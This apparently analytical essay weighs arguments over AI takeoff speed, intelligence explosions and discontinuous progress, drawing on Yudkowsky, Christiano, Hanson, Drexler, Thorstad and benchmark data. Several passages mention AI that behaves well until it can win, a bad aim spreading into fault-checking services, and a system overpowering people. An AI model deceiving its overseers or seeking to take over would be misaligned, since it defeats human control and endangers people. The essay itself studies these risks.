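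This takeoff would still be fast in the ordinary sense. Christiano describes AI research speeding up until its doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three. If the halving continued, all the doublings together would take less than 24 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate between the two, reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

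His version would give governments and researchers more warning, but it would also make the outcome harder to steer, because no single group would control events. People might still lose their influence gradually.

### A test based on world output

Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while doubling in one requires 100 per cent. He also expects output to double in eight years, which takes roughly 9 per cent annual growth, before it doubles in two, which takes 41 per cent. Astral Codex Ten estimates that world output currently doubles about every 25 years, which means it grows by just under 3 per cent a year.

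According to Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings of world output since the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the current one has taken longer still. None was four times as fast as the one before it. Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, looked further back for sudden accelerations in a study for AI Impacts. He found a possible exception around 9000 BC, when output probably had not doubled in the previous 24,000 years. This coincides with the start of farming, one of Hanson's two transitions.

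The evidence for all this is thin. Hanson and Christiano both rely on figures that the economist Brad DeLong compiled, so their agreement about the distant past isn't independent confirmation. Doubling times also stopped getting shorter around 1975, which means AI would have to restart the acceleration.

Gradual progress in AI could also fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI makes up a tiny but rapidly growing share of output and has little visible effect until it is nearly transformative. If the AI share of output triples every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent, total output grows by about 119 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and Christiano's prediction comes true. If the AI share quadruples instead, output grows by only 67 per cent in those four years and the prediction fails, although AI has improved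 just as smoothly.

Christiano's prediction could come true even if one company supplied all the AI that doubled world output in four years, so its success would not show that many projects had shared in the takeoff. The prediction is about how much the economy changes before the final burst of growth. To draw a conclusion about who is ahead, he also needs his argument about competition.

### First flights and critical piles

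Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have forerunners, but he argues that one with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. He says nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also cites the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an AI whose intelligence triples every year. Going from an IQ of 5 to 15 might produce a paper in a minor journal, but the same rate of progress would transform society when it took the AI from 66 to 200.

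Christiano replies that it matters whether the first version of a technology comes before the technology is good enough to have a very large effect. He thinks it usually comes somewhat before. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew, but nobody could have run an airline with it. In 2021 he made the same point about Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, which he called a far better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. The atomic bomb is a much harder case for his view, because the first ones used in war destroyed two cities. If AGI is like the bomb, the first working version will already be powerful enough to be decisive.

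Christiano also argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour earlier. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where a tiny increase in k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, was enough to make the chain reaction self-sustaining.

Christiano can use this arithmetic to give a partial answer, because people will keep making improvements while the AI is below the threshold. If each improvement leads to half of another on average, each human discovery eventually yields two improvements, counting itself. At 0.9 it yields ten, and at 0.99 a hundred. AI research would therefore speed up enormously before it could run without people. But the world would get much warning only if AI took a long time to get from 0.9 to 1, and we can't calculate how long that would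 take from the arithmetic alone.

Christiano admits that the comparison with chimpanzees is awkward for his view. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are about as large a share of the time since complex animals appeared as one year is of the history of AI, though it calls the comparison very forced. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so a similarly fast transition in AI would fail Christiano's test. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that has never had a sales department. Sales leap when it opens one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so earlier. Even if one small design change could add as much to an AI as it did to the human brain, developers who test every small gain might get there in several steps.

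### Regulators and neglected ideas

Yudkowsky's argument that regulators would slow the spread of AI also counts against Christiano's test. On his account, an AI company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. Christiano finds this believable for some countries but improbable for the whole world, because somebody would be willing to build the factories, solar panels, robots and chips.

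But a few willing countries might not be enough to meet Christiano's test. If they produced a fifth of world output and the other countries' output did not grow, their economies would have to grow sixfold in four years for world output to double. Regulation is therefore a serious objection to his forecast of world output. It has much less force against his claim that several projects would have AI of similar strength, because companies can compete in the laboratory even while regulators keep their products off the market.

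The more important objection to that claim is Yudkowsky's point that breakthroughs often come from neglected ideas, away from where most of the money goes. When about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, companies were spending billions on software, but no other group of that size with similar computing power was trying to build the same thing. AGI could come from a similarly unpopular project, and its discoverers might then get far ahead before anyone copied them.

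Christiano thinks AlphaGo shows what happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. The jump was worth perhaps a few years of progress, and he expects smaller jumps in a field where many companies have already invested heavily. He says two developments would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view. One is a leap in spending on AI research from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. The other is a period in which people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, and then suddenly start, which he thinks would make a sudden takeoff very likely.

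Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet that could settle their disagreement before the end of the world. Yudkowsky did say that if AI clearly caused world output to grow by 10 per cent in a year, that would fit Christiano's view much better than his own.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questions whether there has to be a "first AGI". *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report on what he calls comprehensive AI services, begins with how researchers build AI. They gather data, design systems, train them and test the results. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, and each improvement speeds up the next round of research. Drexler therefore accepts recursive self-improvement, but he expects it to happen across an industry rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself.

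The products of this process would be services, each with a limited job. One might translate documents, another design a circuit and a third check the circuit for faults. Together they could do anything an AGI could do, including developing a new service when someone needed it. None would need plans for the world or need to keep working after finishing its job. A company that wanted a new drug could use one service to propose molecules, others to predict their side effects and a laboratory to test them, with people choosing the goal and approving the next step.

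Drexler argues that developers would gain little by building a single, self-directed superintelligence, since AI services could already do the work. He doesn't claim that such a system is impossible, but he argues that by the time anyone built one, others would have superhuman services to defend themselves with. This challenges the idea that the first such system would face a defenseless world.

The main difficulty with Drexler's proposal is competition. Having a person approve every step slows the work down, so a company that lets its AI run a whole project may beat one that requires approval. Large language models also fit the proposal only partly. People do use them for limited tasks, as Drexler expected, but the same model may translate, write code and plan a research project. If it acquired a bad aim in training, that aim could appear in many services at once, possibly including the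 service that checks for faults.

### Where the authors stand

In 2023, Hanson restated his view that the transition would last about ten years and lead to an economy that doubles every few months. He thought ten years would be plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal AIs with the wrong aims. In his view, a system would need far more than intelligence to kill everyone. It would also need its own goals and plans, and it would have to manage the coordination problems that come with enormous size. His argument about testing is weakest against the AI Yudkowsky imagines, which behaves well until it can win.

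In 2022, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three. Neither his estimate nor Hanson's restatement was a response to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Yudkowsky restated his position in his 2025 book with Soares, and it no longer depends on his being right in this debate. He had already told Christiano in 2021 that he would still expect everyone to die if AGI came from many small innovations in a crowded market.

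## The case that no intelligence explosion follows

Yudkowsky, Hanson, Christiano and Drexler disagree about who would share in a takeoff, but all of them expect AI to speed up its own development. Thorstad doubts that the speed-up would go far. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and that it may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that others expect after that.

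### How much growth an explosion needs

Ordinary exponential growth is too slow for what most writers mean by an explosion. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Bostrom instead uses a hyperbolic model, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad stresses that this accelerating growth would have to continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. Many things grow quickly for a while and then level off, so a few years of fast progress would be poor evidence of such sustained growth.

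People have long misread such curves. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people predict technological change, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams turned the doubling of coal output into a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he expected the rate of technological progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Thorstad concludes that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its advocates need equally strong evidence. Fisher and Severini also place a heavy burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI will inevitably transform society. Someone who predicts a thousandfold gain in eighteen months has far more to prove than someone who predicts a tenfold gain in five years, but a tenfold gain might be enough to upset the balance between rival companies or governments. Thorstad replies that anyone who predicts catastrophe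 from smaller gains must still explain how a system with ordinary means, such as hacking skill and money, could overpower people who had more time to respond.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything. The later ones live deeper and are warier, so each takes longer to catch.

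His examples come from several industries. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The computer industry is the most relevant case. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity fell eighteenfold, because companies put in vastly more effort.

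AI systems doing research would also face diminishing returns. Thorstad accepts that they could cope better than humans with the volume of existing knowledge, which is one reason human research slows down. But the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them, and even a mild decline in returns becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

The usual reply is that AI could supply enormous numbers of researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. The chip figures give some idea of what this might achieve. If research effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. An AI that supplied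 more than 14 per cent extra research each time its ability doubled would more than offset a decline in research productivity of that size.

However, AI research may use up its ideas faster than chip research did, and a hundred thousand copies of one model may not accomplish as much as a hundred thousand scientists. The copies may all think of the same experiments, and they would have to share the same computers to run them. Extra researchers are a good reason to doubt that harder ideas must stop an explosion, but they don't show that one will happen.

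### Physical limits and computing power

The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and quantum effects make smaller ones unreliable. Packing more transistors into the same space takes more energy, which can overheat the circuit, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Most of the forecasters Thorstad cites think Moore's law will end in the 2020s or has already ended. He expects any other route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually.

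But an intelligence explosion doesn't need unlimited room for improvement. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at very low power, and a ceiling at a thousand times human ability would still allow ten doublings. Software can also improve without smaller transistors. Thorstad suggests that well-studied methods such as search algorithms and neural networks might already be close to the best achievable, but he doesn't measure how close. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off and expects a new one to take over every time. Computing has developed that way so far, but the next technology may not arrive before the current one stalls.

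Physical limits make a better argument about speed. Mines, factories and power stations take years to build, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

He also questions how much intelligence extra computing power adds. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

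Whether progress counts as linear depends on the unit, and intelligence has no agreed unit. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it doesn't help his opponents, who need a unit before they can say that intelligence will grow exponentially.

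### What Chalmers and Bostrom have to prove

Chalmers published the best-known philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion in 2010. In his argument, as in Good's, machines design better machines. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If intelligence grew by 10 per cent in each generation, it would rise a thousandfold in 73 generations, or about 17 months at one generation a week. If the gains started at 10 per cent but each was only nine-tenths as large as the previous one, intelligence would never reach three times its starting level. Chalmers therefore needs the thesis to hold, at least roughly, through a long series of generations.

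His evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had found the easy ideas. He also objects that the reasoning confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer, and Turing's achievements suggest that his own design ability was far above average. The machines he designed may have had no design ability at all, so they are little help in predicting what a machine would build next.

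Thorstad is right about the example, but the thesis could still be true over some range. Comparing how much successive AI systems contribute to research would provide better evidence for it.

Thorstad also examines Bostrom's reasons for thinking that AI will stay easy to improve. He accepts that more data, better hardware and speeding up a computer copy of a human brain would bring gains, but he sees no reason to expect gains large and lasting enough for superintelligence. Humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, for instance, and they have brought only limited gains. Bostrom also suggests that a single missing insight might be holding AI back, and that AI might improve rapidly once general reasoning came to dominate its work. Thorstad thinks both suggestions restate the hope that an explosion will happen without adding evidence for it.

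Thorstad's most damaging criticism concerns Bostrom's hyperbolic model, which requires AI to become easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. To support this, Bostrom supposes that a system doubles in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he says would roughly match Moore's law combined with advances in software. But chipmakers achieved their doublings with rapidly growing effort, and a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as intelligent. Thorstad argues that with these errors corrected, Bostrom's model wouldn't produce even exponential growth.

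### Weak links

If a job takes people 100 hours and a machine can do 90 hours of that work instantly, people still need 10 hours for the rest. The job then goes ten times as fast, and improving the machine's performance on its share saves no more time. Thorstad applies this to AI self-improvement, where one slow step could hold up each round of improvement.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply the same idea to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They start from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that when an industry such as farming becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and its share of the economy often shrinks. More and more spending then goes to work that is hard to improve, and that work limits how fast the economy grows. In one of their models, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year.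 The economy approaches full automation, but growth stays steady.

This happens because the tasks are complements, so more of one can't make up for too little of another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put software at about 2 per cent of American output. They calculate that if AI could do all software work with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 2 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by even less with their preferred value of 0.3. At 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of output would add only 18 per cent.

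These figures leave the output of all other work unchanged. If workers displaced by AI from cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and raised output there by half, the same formula would give a total gain of about 78 per cent. Office workers couldn't become nurses and electricians overnight, but many could change jobs over a decade or two.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation speeding up both production and research. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti therefore allow for an explosion and mainly dispute how soon it could come.

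Their account of the past supports the view that weak links matter. They calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth, because better machines for tasks already automated would have achieved little alone. However, they estimated how much automation occurred by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

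The main reply is that AI can also work on the bottlenecks. If AI has cut a 100-hour job to ten hours of waiting for experiments, and then finds a way to learn as much from half of them, the job takes five hours and is twenty times as fast as it was originally. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reports a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can go to infinity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because its author expects automation to come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

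A laboratory also does fewer kinds of work than an economy. It doesn't need to automate unrelated work, such as teaching kindergarten, to automate AI research. The weak links that matter to an intelligence explosion are those inside AI development, such as chips, long experiments and human judgement.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) assumes that a fixed share of the decisions in any task are new to the AI and need human judgement, and that a person must also check some of the results. Doubling the size of a task then doubles the human effort it takes, however good the AI becomes. Better AI still reduces that effort, by about seventeenfold in one simulation when the AI correctly guesses 99 per cent of what the person wants instead of none of it. Liang acknowledges that the proportional relationship follows almost directly from his assumptions, and he thinks it would most likely fail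 if AI could keep learning during a task. His model also doesn't cover an AI that pursued its own goals, the kind of system that worries Yudkowsky, because it wouldn't need people to specify those goals.

Slow growth wouldn't necessarily mean safety. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the dangers closer, because breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

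### AI as a normal technology

In the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They think AI could transform the world as those did, but that people will put it to use gradually and can keep control of it as they do.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. Narayanan's slides based on the essay give an example from programming. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Individuals then begin to make simple apps with the editor, and later, as habits adapt, people might come to expect software tailored to each of them. Each stage has its own pace, and a model's test scores don't show whether the products built on it are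 useful. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone gives power. Yudkowsky's example of the one-hour vaccine fits this view, since most of the delay comes after the design. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. In a May 2025 follow-up, they wrote that AGI isn't a milestone, because no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. This contradicts Yudkowsky, who expects a system to become decisive once it can defeat everyone else.

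The argument that adoption will be slow is persuasive for hospitals, courts and most businesses, but much less so for AI research. An AI company can start using its new model the day training finishes, with no outside customer to convince. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore doesn't rule out the kind of software explosion Forethought describes. The resulting system would still have to act in the outside world to gain power there, and doubts about whether intelligence brings power matter most at that point.

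*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

### Sceptical claims that 2026 has weakened

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that sixty years after Good's paper there were "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. Self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains for a round or two and then stalled, and human researchers had come up with every major new design.

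Within months, the division of labour looked less clear. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said had helped to build itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the company as saying that many of its researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier. A company's praise for its own product is weak evidence of how much its research has sped up, and the work OpenAI described falls well short of the sustained, autonomous self-improvement that El Louadi was looking for. But it is no longer safe to assume that AI systems contribute little to their successors. Thorstad's complaint that Bostrom had no evidence for a shift towards self-improvement through general reasoning is also somewhat weaker now that general-purpose models do part of this work.

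El Louadi's evidence for diminishing returns was doubtful even in 2025. He reports that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But the best models were already scoring around 90 per cent, so the gains had to shrink whether or not progress was slowing.

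Thorstad's claim that companies still make progress by using ever more money and computing power is stronger. The arguments about factories, energy and slow experiments also largely hold, because a model that writes code faster doesn't remove those delays. The predicted growth of AI workforces would test his view better than anything available when he wrote. If laboratories gain the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers and progress barely speeds up, he will have been right about how hard the remaining ideas are to find, or about the bottlenecks.

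## Whether AI progress comes in jumps

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most sharply about the last few steps before superintelligence. Christiano expects each new system to be only a little better than the one before, while Yudkowsky thinks one system could be far better than the rest. Past technologies give some idea of how often such jumps happen.

### Counting a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new version reaches 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the new version is 95 years early.

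Because the method subtracts elapsed time, an invention that only makes up the ground lost during a century of standstill counts as a jump of zero. The method also needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend, and someone has to judge the trend's shape. The researchers assumed steady gains or steady percentage growth unless the data clearly showed something else.

They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They also called a jump robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to stand out clearly.

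### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied this method to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Twelve of the trends contained a large, robust jump. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes the ten events that caused these jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

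The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sped up short messages by as much as about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Ships took over a week to carry a message, while the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. At that speed, a written message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was a jump in progress only for shorter messages.

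The researchers found no jump from some famous inventions. Penicillin, for example, didn't cause one in American syphilis deaths. The two AI trends in the study were also smooth. Chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a program about four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in labelling images, though it could be compared with only two earlier years of competition results.

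### What the history implies for AI

The researchers picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so their figures are a loose upper limit for similar technologies. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1 per cent of years, which gives roughly a 2 per cent chance over two decades. These jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of progress in the average trend. The 2 per cent figure is a suitable starting estimate for whether AI will jump in the next twenty years. If we assume that AGI is coming and ask whether the final stretch will be a jump, the estimate should start nearer 14 per cent.

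A century of progress is also an odd threshold for a field about seventy years old. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a two-month lead becomes enormous. A jump worth two years of progress would be far too small to count as even moderate in the study, yet it might decide which project wins. The rarity of large jumps is decent evidence against an AI that arrives like the atomic bomb, but weak evidence against a jump big enough to change the balance between rivals.

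Grace separates the features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well it does its job. Jumps were much more common in features. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including less robust jumps, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Brunel's Great Eastern, for example, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. Most AI benchmarks test one narrow ability, so jumps on single benchmarks are to be expected even if general ability improves steadily.

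AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the reasons for thinking that AI will be an exception to gradual progress and finds none of them convincing, though it treats the question as open. One of these reasons is that developers could copy the first AGI onto huge numbers of computers at once. But any software can be copied, and a new audio player usually replaces a slightly worse one that people already have. Copying makes a jump more important if something else has caused one.

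Another argument for jumps is that an AI's skills are uneven. A self-driving car has to match people at every part of driving before it can replace them, and by then it may be far better than they are at noticing cyclists. The number of cyclists hit by cars might then fall suddenly. AI Impacts replies that such jumps should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare, partly because new technology usually helps people with a job before it takes the job over. That reply is weaker for an AI that can take over a whole job as soon as its developers release it.

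The study's most useful finding for AI may be that fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconduction rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that she made this incidental observation quickly and that somebody should check it. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

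### The record since 2023

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI reports as a 90 per cent acceleration. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024.

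In June 2024 the highest score was 130, by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 142.7. At 8 points a year, that gain would have taken nineteen months, but it took six, so by AI Impacts' method o1 was about thirteen months early. That is far less than ten years but several times the lead that OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*.

Other companies soon caught up with o1. According to Epoch AI's table of scores, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached 139.7 in January 2025, Anthropic reached 141.8 in February, and Google passed o1 at the end of March. Hanson would have predicted this, since a good idea spread to other companies within weeks or months. But this is only one case, and it came when AI was doing little of the research.

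Since September 2024 the top score has climbed in nearly a straight line, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The biggest departure from that line after o1 was OpenAI's o3, which came out sixteen days after the previous record-holder and beat it by about as many points as the trend adds in nine weeks. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave the newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 167, which is also close to the line, at seventeen points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier. We can't predict future progress from a straight line alone, because the middle of an S-curve also looks straight.

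Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether AI progress had sped up. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four records of AI capabilities, then tested how well each curve predicted the later part. On three of the records, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. A one-off jump separated the lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep bending upwards did almost as well, so the data don't rule out continuing acceleration.

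The fourth record showed no acceleration. It comes from WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. This length, called the time horizon, is based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows less than fourfold in a year at the first rate and about seventeenfold at the last. METR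 later corrected an error that had inflated recent results by up to 20 per cent, and other estimates since then have put the doubling time at about four months.

The trend is now hard to measure. In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A model that could handle a month of work might score about the same as one that could handle three days.

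### How scale and set-up create a jump

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. That step equaled three million years of progress if explosives had been gaining a fixed amount of power each year, but fewer than 6,000 if they had been gaining a fixed percentage. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years from the full data.

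The bomb was a jump on either scale, but whether other developments count as jumps can depend on the trend they are compared with. If ships were growing at a constant percentage rate, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size within a couple of decades. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Likewise, a forecaster who already expects explosive growth in AI will see fewer jumps than one who expects the present rate to continue.

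The lack of an agreed unit for intelligence affects ECI too. *General capability*, an essay on this problem, compares the index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are both 15 points only because the designers built the scale that way. The straight line in ECI therefore partly reflects how the index was built. Progress sounds explosive when measured by METR's doubling task lengths and calm when measured by Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year, although both describe much the same models.

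ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. The rate of improvement rose from about 7 percentage points a month to about 24, which looks like a sharp acceleration.

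Each score can also be treated as a chance of success and converted to odds, which were 1 to 199 in March, about 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds grew roughly threefold a month in both periods, so progress on this scale did not accelerate. Three scores can't establish a trend, and neither scale is the correct one. But a percentage has to move slowly near 0 and 100, so it tends to show a leap in the middle even if the model is improving steadily.

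Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed for managing Astra's memory. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model can see and remember. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models from different companies. Measured in odds, changing the harness raised the score more than six months of new models did.

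The foundation is right to use the lower score when comparing models. A company that wants to use the model, or a person worried about what it might do, should also care about the higher one. If a new harness can add that much in a day, a system's abilities could jump after its release without any change to the model.

### Scoring the debaters

Several of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 predictions were about conditions that would help one project jump ahead, though most weren't about jumps themselves. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts. Hanson thought it promising and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world, and today's leading models don't need it. He was also right to doubt Hanson's view that brain copies would come first, although both men were very unsure about dates.

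Hanson did better on whether AI projects could share their improvements. Yudkowsky doubted they could because their designs were incompatible. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as steam cars and other early experiments gave way to a standard kind of car. Most leading models now use one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. Yudkowsky was partly right, because two models trained separately still can't easily exchange what they have learned.

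Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He estimated that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson expected advances to come mainly when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods on a larger scale. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months, and most major advances depended on it. Someone may still write the program Yudkowsky had in mind, but a small team is less likely to leap ahead in secret as long as progress depends on enormous data centres.

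Their disagreement about insights is harder to score. Yudkowsky expected that getting from the AI of 2008 to superhuman AI would take about ten deep insights, and Hanson expected it to take thousands of small ones. The transformer was a single powerful idea, but the gains from one model to the next seem to come from many small changes. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in 2017 without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence for his view. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's belief that accumulated human knowledge matters most. Overall, Hanson's predictions have held up somewhat better, mainly because he was right about sharing and hardware.

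In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the probability that by 2025 an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky said more than 16 per cent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

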